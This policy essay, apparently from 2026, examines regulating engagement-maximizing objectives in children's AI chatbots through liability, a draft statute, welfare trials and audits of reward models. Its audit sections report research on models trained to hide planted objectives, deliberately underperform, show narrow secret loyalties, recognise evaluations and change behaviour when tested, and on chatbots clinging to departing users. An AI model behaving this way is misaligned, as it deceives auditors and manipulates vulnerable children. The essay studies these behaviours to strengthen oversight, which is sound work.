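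In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit allowed about 2,400 addiction suits to proceed, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026). Meta had wanted an early ruling that Section 230 protected it. The court said the statute can be a defence to liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

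Some parties that bear the costs of harm to children cannot recover them in court. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### Whether liability would change objectives

Liability can give a company the right incentive without telling it how to train a model, but only if enough harmed children win in court, and many never do. Suppose that maximizing return visits earns a company an extra $30 million a year and seriously harms ten children a year, and that a jury would award each of them $6 million. If every family won, the company would owe $60 million and would do better to drop the objective. If one family in ten won, it would owe $6 million and come out $24 million ahead. Liability would change the objective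 only if at least half of the families won. Punitive damages can make up some of the difference, but few families can prove that a chatbot, rather than an earlier illness or trouble at school, caused the harm.

Liability also does little about small harms. Nobody will sue because a cliffhanger kept a child up half an hour late, even if it did the same to a million others. And a company that loses doesn't learn from the verdict which measure would have been acceptable. The cautious response is to remove children altogether, as Character.AI largely did, but this also takes companions away from lonely teenagers who benefit from them.

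Lawsuits have two advantages over a rule. They give lawyers access to internal documents, which is how the jury in Los Angeles saw Zuckerberg's targets. They also work when a company evades a rule by maximizing a similar measure instead of conversation length, because a family has to prove harm, not that the company used a forbidden metric. But the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to stop writing their targets down, whereas a statute can require them to keep records.

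A rule set in advance is a better way than liability to change what companies maximize, because it applies before anyone is hurt and specifies what they must change. Liability is also subject to the First Amendment, which limits the damages that courts can award for speech.

A statute forbidding certain training rewards could also help families who sue. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as evidence of negligence, so a family whose child had used a chatbot trained with a forbidden reward would find it easier to persuade a jury that the design was careless. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot harmed the child.

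## A draft rule on objectives, tested on five products

The evidence that chatbots harm children is weak, so a statute that forbids certain training rewards needs a justification that doesn't depend on it. The best available argument has three premises. Optimization keeps producing new ways to raise a measure, so lists of banned features become outdated. Children can't protect themselves from the result. Developers choose the measure, so it is fair to hold them responsible for that choice.

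### The argument and its critics

Simulations by Williams and colleagues support the first premise. When they filtered out lies about bookings, the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling. They got similar results with a second training method, and they attribute this behavior to the feedback rather than the algorithm. This is a reason for a rule to name the measure and cover every technique that raises it.

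Lists of banned features may also target the wrong behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked to versions of one model that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to raise or lower its warmth and talk of feelings. Users liked the moderately relationship-seeking versions best, and their attachment also peaked at a moderate setting. California's SB 1119 targets "excessive praise or flattery", and China's Measures target "excessively" catering to users. A company that maximized engagement would probably settle on a moderate setting, which neither wording clearly covers.

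A critic could reply that what a model is trained to maximize doesn't determine its behaviour. El and Zou trained two models to win over the same kind of simulated audience. In one, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the other, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although that model also became more engaging. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of their ten comparisons, so the objective made harm likely but didn't determine what kind. This is a good reason to keep some content rules alongside a rule on objectives. It also shows how hard it would be to list every bad behaviour in advance.

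On the second premise, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. They describe a chatbot that threatened to harm itself when a user tried to leave. The pressure came from the simulated relationship, so learning to ignore notifications would not have protected a child from it. Of the 52 kinds of protective measure in the studies, researchers had evaluated only 13, and 24 had only been proposed. None of the measures changed how a company aligns its model.

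Ambrose would leave most of these decisions to parents, arguing that what is "addictive" for one child may be valuable for another. Parents know their children better than a legislature does, but they can't change what a chatbot was trained to maximize. Ambrose acknowledges that supervision also has risks, since conversation logs can expose a teenager whose parents don't have her interests at heart. A rule on training would protect her without anyone reading what she wrote.

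One objection to the third premise is that engagement is a reasonable thing to choose. In *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, published by Tech Policy Press, Jonathan Stray, who studies recommendation systems, argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. Ambrose makes a similar point about flattery, which users prefer even when it comes with bad advice.

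The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. At the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Users never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health. Yet they felt sadder when conversations ended. People can evidently come to want something more while liking it less, and a count of return visits doesn't distinguish wanting from liking. However, the participants had agreed to chat every weekday, so the trial didn't measure how often they would have returned by choice.

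The most practical objection is that companies may respond to any strict rule by shutting children out. Saha and colleagues note that this would not help teenagers who turned to AI companions because they were lonely. Whether companies would keep serving children depends on how clear the rule is and how much it costs to follow.

### A short draft

Clarity is the main demand of the Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), which asks for defined, testable requirements in place of judgments about a chatbot's tone. A rule on objectives could read as follows:

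1. "Child" means a user under 18.
2. "AI product" means a product that uses a machine-learning model to compose or select what a child sees or hears.
3. "Engagement measure" means a record or prediction of how long or how much children use a product, whether or how soon they return to it, or their emotional reactions to it.
4. A company may not use an engagement measure to train an AI product that children use, to select its training data, to rank its possible replies, or to decide whether to release or keep a version or feature.
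5. A company may still use these measures to find faults, detect danger to a child, reduce excessive use, send bills and plan capacity. A measure of skill, such as correct answers, is not an engagement measure merely because a child has to use the product to produce it.

Clause 3 mentions predictions because a reward model predicts what users will do. Clause 4 mentions ranking because Chai prolonged conversations by choosing among draft replies, without training the chatbot itself to prolong them.

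The second variant replaces the ban in clause 4 with a duty to test. A company may use an engagement measure for those purposes only if a randomized trial with children shows that a welfare measure, such as sleep or learning, doesn't fall by more than a fixed margin. A regulator would list the welfare measures and margins for each kind of product.

The Reason Foundation recommends a good-faith defence for Washington's law, and such a defence would suit both variants. It could protect a company that made reasonable efforts to find out users' ages but still trained on the behaviour of some children who posed as adults.

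### Five products

The makers of five hypothetical products have made different choices about what to maximize.

| Product | What the company maximizes | Under the ban | Under the welfare duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutor | Test scores in training, weekly returns when choosing versions | Caught for the returns, perhaps wrongly | Allowed if learning holds up |
| Reading app with streaks | Reading scores; it copied the streaks from a rival | Escapes | Escapes |
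| Storytelling toy | Laughter and gasps that its microphone picks up | Caught | Allowed if sleep holds up |
| Companion | Thumbs-up ratings only | Unclear | Unclear |
| General assistant | Adults' return visits | Escapes | Escapes |

The tutor is the awkward case for the ban because a child who never comes back learns nothing from it. The company therefore has a good reason to prefer the version that brings children back each week. The ban would make the company choose by test scores alone, which take longer to collect. The welfare duty handles this better, as long as children take the test without the tutor. Saha and colleagues cite a study in which step-by-step AI help with writing made weaker students more reliant on it. A tutor that did the same could raise scores inside the app while leaving children less able to work alone.

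The reading app's streak counts how many days in a row a child has opened the app and returns to zero if she misses one. Neither variant of the rule applies, because the company copied streaks without measuring anything, though both would apply if it had tested streaks and kept them because they raised return visits. Colorado's ban on unpredictable rewards wouldn't cover streaks either, because they are predictable. The U.S. Senate's *KOSA 2025* (2025), a version of the Kids Online Safety Act, defines "design feature" broadly enough to cover them, since it includes anything that will "encourage or increase the frequency, time spent, or activity of minors". But that definition would also cover a second chapter good enough to keep a child reading. Legislators who object to streaks should name them in a feature rule. Ambrose, who opposes most restrictions, accepts that rewards for daily log-ins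 can manipulate children and wants parents to be able to turn them off.

The storytelling toy shows why the draft rule covers emotional reactions. Laughter is a fair sign of a good story, and the rule would wrongly prohibit training that only taught the toy better jokes. But a toy rewarded for strong reactions might also learn to say that it is cold and frightened when the child puts it away. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* distinguishes products that comfort users from products that seem to need the user's care, and argues that companies paid for engagement have an incentive to build products that seem to need care. A list of banned features aimed at comfort and flattery could miss a toy that begs for a blanket. The draft rule would remove the reward for begging, and the company could still lawfully use parents' ratings of the stories instead.

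The companion exposes a flaw in the draft. A thumbs-up may mean "that was correct" or "that made me feel good", and only the second is an emotional reaction. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that ratings can reward flattery, so clause 3 should name approval ratings. The tutor's maker would then lose a useful signal about confusing explanations, but clause 5 would still let it use thumbs-down ratings to find faults. Even with this change, the welfare duty is weak for the companion, because a trial that compared averages would barely detect harm to a small minority like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

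The draft rule does not apply to the general assistant because it covers only training on children's behaviour. If legislators also forbade companies to give children a model optimized on adults' engagement, the assistant's maker would have to build a separate model for children, stop using engagement measures for adults, or exclude children. Excluding children is the cheapest option and the one critics fear. As a compromise, legislators could require a separate children's version only from companies above a certain size, which can afford one.

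### When engagement rises by 10% and sleep falls

Spotify's method for deciding whether to release a change offers a template for the welfare duty. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) distinguishes success metrics, which should rise, from guardrail metrics, which must not fall by more than a set margin. Each guardrail metric gets a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the fall is at least as large as the margin, and the company has to show that it is smaller.

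Suppose the toy's maker gives 2,000 children a new version and 2,000 the old one for eight weeks. Average use rises from 40 to 44 minutes a day, or 10%. Average sleep falls from 540 to 536 minutes a night. The regulator has set a margin of five minutes, and children's sleep varies with a standard deviation of 45 minutes. The uncertainty in the comparison is

standard error = 45 × √(2 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 1.4 minutes

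and the worst change that the data leave plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

−4 − (1.645 × 1.4) ≈ −6.3 minutes

The new version fails because the company can't rule out a fall of more than five minutes, even though the measured fall is smaller than the margin.

If the law merely required "no significant fall in sleep", the company could make the test easier to pass by running a smaller trial. With 200 children in each group, the standard error is 4.5 minutes, so a fall of four minutes wouldn't be statistically significant and the company could report no effect. The same trial would fail the non-inferiority test, even if sleep hadn't changed. The burden of this protection falls on small companies, because a product with no effect on sleep would need about 1,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of passing.

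Even in a large trial, an average can hide serious harm to a small share of children. If 3% of children lose two hours of sleep and the others lose none, the average falls by 3.6 minutes. With 20,000 children in each group, the worst plausible change would be about −4.3 minutes and the product would pass, even though 30,000 of every million users would lose two hours. The duty should therefore also limit the share of children who lose more than, say, an hour.

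The rule also has to specify what happens after a failure. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated testing system for commercial recommendation systems in which guardrails mainly flag risks for human review. The system blocks only severe deterioration outright, and it weighs metrics against one another instead of letting a single one decide. That is sensible for choosing between music and podcasts, but if a company could weigh a child's lost sleep against extra revenue in the same way, the rule would impose no real duty.

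Under the ban, by contrast, the company may not use the 10% rise as a reason to release the new version of the toy, regardless of its effect on sleep. But it may release the same version because parents preferred its stories, and in that case nobody has to measure sleep.

Combining the variants would work better than using either alone. The ban could be the default, and a company could earn an exemption by passing the welfare test. The tutor's maker could probably pass, since it already tests what children learn. The companion's maker would struggle to find a benefit to test, which is a reason to be wary of letting it maximize engagement.

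### Finding a substitute for a banned measure

A company that couldn't use return visits might look for something else that predicts them. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, developed a method for doing this because return visits come too late and too rarely to train on directly. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, began with 174 features of users' behaviour and expanded them into about a thousand candidates. They then trained a model to predict which occasional users would become regular ones. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth were among the best predictors, so Pinterest rewarded its recommendation system for producing these behaviours. Engagement and retention improved in live tests.

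The maker of a companion chatbot could run the same search on children's conversations. It might find that children who name their character or tell it a secret are more likely to return the next day. The company might then reward the chatbot for getting children to do these things, which clause 3 doesn't mention.

Repairing the rule by banning any measure that correlates with engagement would go too far, since children who answer more sums correctly may also come back more often. The correlation can also depend on the analysis. In the Pinterest study, the number of clicks predicted regular use under one adjustment of the data and the opposite under another. A company could choose whichever adjustment made its measure appear to comply.

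Clause 3 would be better if it also covered any measure that a company chose *because* it predicts engagement. A search for such measures, like Pinterest's, leaves records of that reason. The addition would miss a company that correctly guessed such a measure and wrote nothing down. It would also miss paid annotators who prefer engaging replies, as at Meta, unless the rule covered their instructions too. Covering those instructions would invite a stronger free speech challenge.

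### Choosing a better objective

Some reformers would rather tell companies what to maximize. The *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, would require platforms to set minors' recommendation systems by default to maximize "long-term user value". Legislators have introduced versions of the bill in Minnesota and Illinois, and parts of it in Alabama, according to the institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. The bill is the closest existing model for a rule on objectives, though it covers feeds and search results, not chatbots.

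The phrase "long-term value" is easy to abuse without a definition. Pinterest's researchers use it to describe a system that targets retention. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify pursues long-term satisfaction with a model of "stickiness", which predicts how strong a listening habit a user will form. Either company could say it already maximizes long-term value, much as broadcasters relabelled cartoons as educational.

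The model bill defines long-term user value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", and the evidence for it has to come from surveys or from information that users deliberately provide. Clicks, viewing time and likes don't count. Platforms would also have to keep a group of users on the old design for at least 12 months, publish how that group compares with users on the new design, and pay for an independent audit of the results.

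These definitions would need revising before they could apply to a chatbot. The bill counts "prompts" as information that users deliberately provide, which makes sense for a search box. But everything a child says to a companion chatbot is a prompt, so a company might cite "I love talking to you" as evidence of the child's considered preferences. The Institute's report, *Better Feeds*, adds that platforms that know too little about what benefits minors should give them a feed that isn't personalized. A chatbot has no equivalent fallback, because even the simplest one responds to what the child has just said.

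The bill lets the platform choose its own measures of value. This uses the company's knowledge of its product, but it also lets the company pick a survey question that the product already does well on. Letting children, parents or legislators choose has drawbacks too. An eight-year-old can say whether she enjoyed a story, but she has few forward-looking preferences about her reading. Parents have such preferences for their children, but some would choose grades over friendships, and a teenager may reasonably want something else. A legislature that named one goal for every product would repeat the vagueness of "educational and informational needs".

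A public body could consult parents, teachers and children, then publish a short list of acceptable measures for each kind of product. A company would have to choose from that list before running its trial. The Kids Online Safety Act text published by the U.S. Congress is a possible starting point because it defines compulsive usage by its effects on activities such as sleeping, learning and socializing. A tutor could be judged by unaided test scores and a bedtime toy by sleep. For companions, the body would have to decide whether time with friends should rise or merely not fall, which is a judgment about what a good childhood contains. Elected officials should make that judgment publicly, because companies already make it in private when they choose a companion's reward.

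## How an auditor could check what a product was trained to maximize

A ban on engagement measures, like the one in the draft rule, works only if someone outside the company can find out what the company optimized. An auditor could examine how the company trained the product, how its staff chose between versions, or how the finished chatbot behaves. The chatbot's behaviour is the easiest to observe but the weakest evidence of what the company optimized.

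### Evidence from inside the company

The strongest evidence is the reward model and the code that computes the reward. At Chai, an auditor who read the code would have found that a reply counted as good if the user sent more messages after it. An auditor should also ask for any model that ranks draft replies in the live app, since Chai used its reward model there and not in training.

A company might give the auditor a harmless reward model and withhold the real one. To check, the auditor can have the versions of the chatbot from before and after training answer the same few thousand messages, then score both sets of answers with the disclosed model. If the later answers don't score clearly higher, the company probably trained the chatbot towards something else. Higher scores are weaker evidence that the company disclosed everything, because it could also have used a second, undisclosed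 reward.

An auditor should next request the rules for selecting training data. Nie and colleagues list the rules Meta used for its AI characters. At least 10% of the sampled conversations had to be first turns, because first impressions matter, and no single character could supply more than 3%. Meta also monitored the mix of short and long conversations, partly for "power user retention". The auditor should request the instructions for annotators at the same time, since Meta told its annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were. Selection rules are weaker evidence than reward code because a company has many of them, most have an innocent purpose, and their combined effect on the chatbot is hard to predict.

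A/B dashboards and launch memos may be the only evidence of an objective that enters when the company chooses a version. The auditor needs the results for rejected versions as well as released ones. Suppose a company tests five versions for each of five updates and always releases the one with the most return visits. If return visits had nothing to do with its choices, the probability of this would be

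(1/5)⁵ = 1 in 3,125

But a better chatbot may also bring more people back, so a company that cared only about quality could produce the same pattern. An auditor can look for cases where the measures disagreed, such as when children learned more about fractions from one version of a tutor but returned more often to another. This happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering. The update did well in the A/B test, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone did not favour it.

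Staff bonus targets are even weaker evidence of what a product was trained to maximize. A manager whose bonus depends on daily users has a reason to look for a way around any rule on training, but could also reach the target by advertising or by translating the app into Spanish. Targets are mainly useful for deciding which team's records to read first.

An auditor can test an app's behaviour without the company's help by opening accounts as children of different ages and sending the same goodbye messages from each. California's Digital Age Assurance Act will make this easier. Eichen and Leong explain that it requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to pass apps a signal that places the user in one of four brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). Running the same script on four phones, one for each bracket, would show whether an app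 presses a 12-year-old to stay more than it presses an adult, but not whether the company had rewarded this behaviour in training.

### Scoring a child's goodbye

An auditor who has the reward model can test it without seeing any child's data. Suppose a child writes that she has to go to dinner. One possible reply is "Enjoy your dinner!" and another is "Wait, don't leave me yet!" The auditor has the reward model score both and calculates

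gap = score of the clinging reply − score of the accepting reply

A single pair proves little, since the gap may come from the replies' length or punctuation. The auditor therefore writes 400 goodbyes that differ in wording, mood and the child's apparent age, each with two replies of similar length. If the average gap is 0.4 and the gaps have a standard deviation of 2, then

standard error = 2 ÷ √400 = 0.1

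and the 95% range for the average runs from about 0.2 to 0.6. The reward model favours clinging, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

A gap of 0.4 sounds small. Meta's main reward model uses a standard formula in which the predicted chance that one reply beats another is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap), so a clinging reply with this advantage would win 60% of comparisons. Training can magnify that preference. If only these two replies were possible and reinforcement learning ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of clinging by e^(gap/β), where β is the penalty for drifting from the earlier chatbot. For a chatbot that originally clung in 1% of goodbyes, the results would be:

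| Penalty for drifting (β) | Odds multiplied by | Goodbyes with a clinging reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 36% |

The same reward model can therefore be nearly harmless in one product and very harmful in another, so the auditor also has to ask for β, or for the number of drafts if the company uses best-of-N selection.

Researchers already run tests like this for flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took prompts worded to invite agreement, scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and counted the prompts for which the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Using many replies keeps one badly written reply from deciding the result. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. On a set of mathematics questions, the rates for five public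 reward models ranged from 25% to 87%.

A positive gap in the goodbye test shows that training on this reward pushes the chatbot to plead with the child to stay. It doesn't prove that the company used an engagement measure, because paid annotators may like affectionate replies. The auditor can partly distinguish these explanations by adding a reply that is just as warm but lets the child go, such as "I loved our story! Enjoy your dinner." If that reply scores as well as the plea, the reward is for warmth. A negative gap doesn't rule out an engagement measure either, because some engagement signals, such as Meta's hearts, reward goodbyes.

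The average can also hide the children who matter most. Suppose the gap is −0.2 for 95% of the goodbyes but +4 for the 5% in which the child mentions having no friends:

(0.95 × −0.2) + (0.05 × 4) = +0.01

A reward model could look neutral on average while strongly favouring responses that cling to lonely children. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots similarly learned to single out a minority of users, so an auditor should report how strongly the model favours clinging separately for different groups of children.

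### Finding a planted objective

Without training records, an auditor has to infer the objective from the model. Researchers measure how well this works by planting an objective in a model and having others look for it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it did so. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model targeted 52 biases and that some teams spent tens of researcher-hours on the search. It also describes an exercise in which auditors had to tell two models that deliberately underperformed from three that didn't. They classified one of the five correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average.

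Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to reveal the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could do besides chat | Success rate |
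|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Read conversations from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Start the model's replies for it, using many openings written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Have the model write the user's messages, in many settings | 53.2% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Adjust the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

One of the 14 behaviours was a secret aim of making users emotionally attached. The agent found it reliably just by chatting, because it showed up in ordinary replies. This result is encouraging for audits of companion chatbots, at least those that encourage attachment in every user.

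Behaviour that depends on who the user is was much harder to find. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and treated other people normally. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting. When it could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version. A chatbot that flattered only lonely 12-year-olds would pose the same problem, and the same tool might work if the model wrote messages from children like that. Users of an ordinary app can't make the model write their side of the conversation, so the company would have to give the auditor more direct access to the model.

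These success rates depend heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Across all tools, the agent averaged 51% on the easiest group and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chatting by more than about two percentage points. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually in a commercial product.

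Access to a model's internal workings raised the agent's success on the easiest models but lowered it on models trained harder not to confess, partly because the agent followed false leads from noisy readings. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports better results with three planted objectives, one of them to promote an invented dessert brand. The researchers isolated the internal activity tied to each objective in two models and eliminated the behaviour by suppressing that activity. They already knew which prompts would bring out each objective, so an auditor could use this method to confirm a suspicion but would need another way to form one.

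An auditor can use Kocher and colleagues' method without first suspecting a particular objective. The method runs a model and the version it started from on ordinary web text, then records how much further training has raised the score of each possible next word. Words whose scores rise repeatedly, even in unrelated passages, hint at what the training was about. For example, the score for "cake" rises in a model trained on baking documents. In a companion trained to prolong conversations, an auditor might look for words like "stay" or "wait". On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. That is far too few to clear a company, but the words can help an auditor decide what to investigate first.

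Auditors can learn more from the training data than from the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that questioning a model exposed nothing unless the auditors already knew what to look for, whereas an automated check of the training data flagged planted examples.

### Why a clean reward does not guarantee a clean model

Sheshadri and colleagues first planted all their hidden behaviours by training the model to imitate conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. An auditor who asked for the attachment-seeking chatbot's reward model would have found that none existed. A commercial companion chatbot could become clingy through the same kind of training, or through a system prompt instructing it to play a lonely friend.

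A reward can also depart from the principles behind it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model judged replies by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those judgments rewarded sycophancy anyway. An auditor who read only the constitution would have missed this. The reward model gave each trait its own weight, so the researchers could see the problem and add a penalty. The penalty reduced the chatbots' sensitivity to users' opinions but did not eliminate it.

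A clean reward model is a defence against a charge of breaking a rule about what a product is trained to maximize, but not against a charge of breaking a rule about its content.

### Obstacles to an audit

Many chatbot companies buy access to another company's model, then add a character and some further training. The seller may have trained the base model on its own users' reactions, and the buyer can truthfully say that it has no record of this. If the base model is public, as with Llama 3.1, which Meta's characters are built on, an auditor can compare it with the finished product to see what the later training changed. This comparison would miss any engagement training done before the sale, because its effects would be in both models. A law could address this by requiring sellers to certify what they trained their models to maximize.

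An auditor can run the goodbye test on the company's computers and take away only the scores. Companies will object that reward models are trade secrets, which is a reasonable argument against publishing them but a weak one against this kind of audit. However, outsiders can't check the auditor's work.

Children's privacy is a harder problem because some harmful patterns appear only in real conversations. The June draft of California's SB 1119 would have required companies to delete a child's conversations from their systems within 48 hours by default, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This would protect children who confide in a chatbot, but it would also destroy the record of how the chatbot answered them. A company might still have time to extract a training signal from the conversations before deleting them. An auditor could avoid reading the conversations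 by running a program inside the company that counts clinging replies and reports only the totals, but someone would have to check samples to verify the counts.

When the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to look too hard. An accounting firm that asks to see reward models may lose the contract to one that accepts a policy document. A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also plant a known violation in some audits, such as a reward model that gives higher scores to clinging replies, and stop using auditors who miss it.

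A newer problem with behaviour tests is that models increasingly recognize them. In May 2026, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. In one test described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

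Whether a model recognizes a test matters only if that changes what it does, and Anthropic's own figures suggest that it often does. In 43% of the transcripts from the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for an earlier model. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company doesn't say whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

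A chatbot might therefore behave better with an auditor pretending to be a ten-year-old than with a real ten-year-old. This problem is probably worse for general assistants built on the most capable models than for cheap companions built on small ones. It is also a reason to rank reward code and launch records above behaviour tests, since the contents of code and records don't change when an auditor reads them.

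### What existing regimes could detect

Under SB 1119, existing chatbots need their first independent audits by 2029. The June draft called for annual audits and confidential reports to the attorney general, who could share them with prosecutors and, under confidentiality agreements, with researchers. It left the details to the attorney general's regulations. An auditor who checked only the duties listed in the enacted law would look at time limits, default settings and risk assessments, and could approve a product that used Chai's reward model. Eichen and Leong note that only the duties on determining age would apply to a company that identifies and excludes minors, so such a company would avoid even this check.

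The EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since 2023. The platform pays the auditor, but the auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. Auditors can demand relevant data and enter the platform's premises, so they would have a good chance of discovering that a video feed maximizes viewing time. But their job is to judge whether the platform assessed and reduced its risks, and maximizing viewing time isn't a violation in itself. The audit requirement probably doesn't cover a standalone AI companion.

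In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Chai was not included. The agency can issue such orders for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It asked, among other things, how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. A company that lies takes a serious legal risk, so a direct question about reward models should get a true answer. But the agency relies on the companies' descriptions and doesn't test the models itself. Similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 did not lead to a report until September 2024, and a companion app can go through many versions in that time.

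Evaluators who work inside AI companies have the best access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. The company can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organizations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These evaluators could quickly find a reward model or a launch memo, but they are mainly concerned with catastrophic risk rather than with how products affect children. The arrangements are also voluntary, and a company that wants to hide an engagement reward has little reason to let evaluators in.

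The table gives rough estimates of whether each regime would discover three ways of maximizing engagement.

| Regime | Reward for long conversations | Training data chosen for long conversations | Launches decided by return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 audit of the listed duties only | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| SB 1119 audit with training and launch records | Very likely | Likely | Likely |
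| Digital Services Act audit, for a large platform | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| FTC order | Likely, if it asks | Possible | Likely, if it asks |
| Embedded evaluators | Very likely, if within their scope | Likely, if within their scope | Likely, if within their scope |

Data selection is the hardest of the three to detect because it can be one threshold among dozens, in a script the company has since replaced. A duty to keep records would help most with this. If a company had to keep every reward model, selection rule and A/B result for five years, and an executive had to sign a statement that the records were complete, an auditor could reconstruct how the company built a chatbot even after it changed the code.
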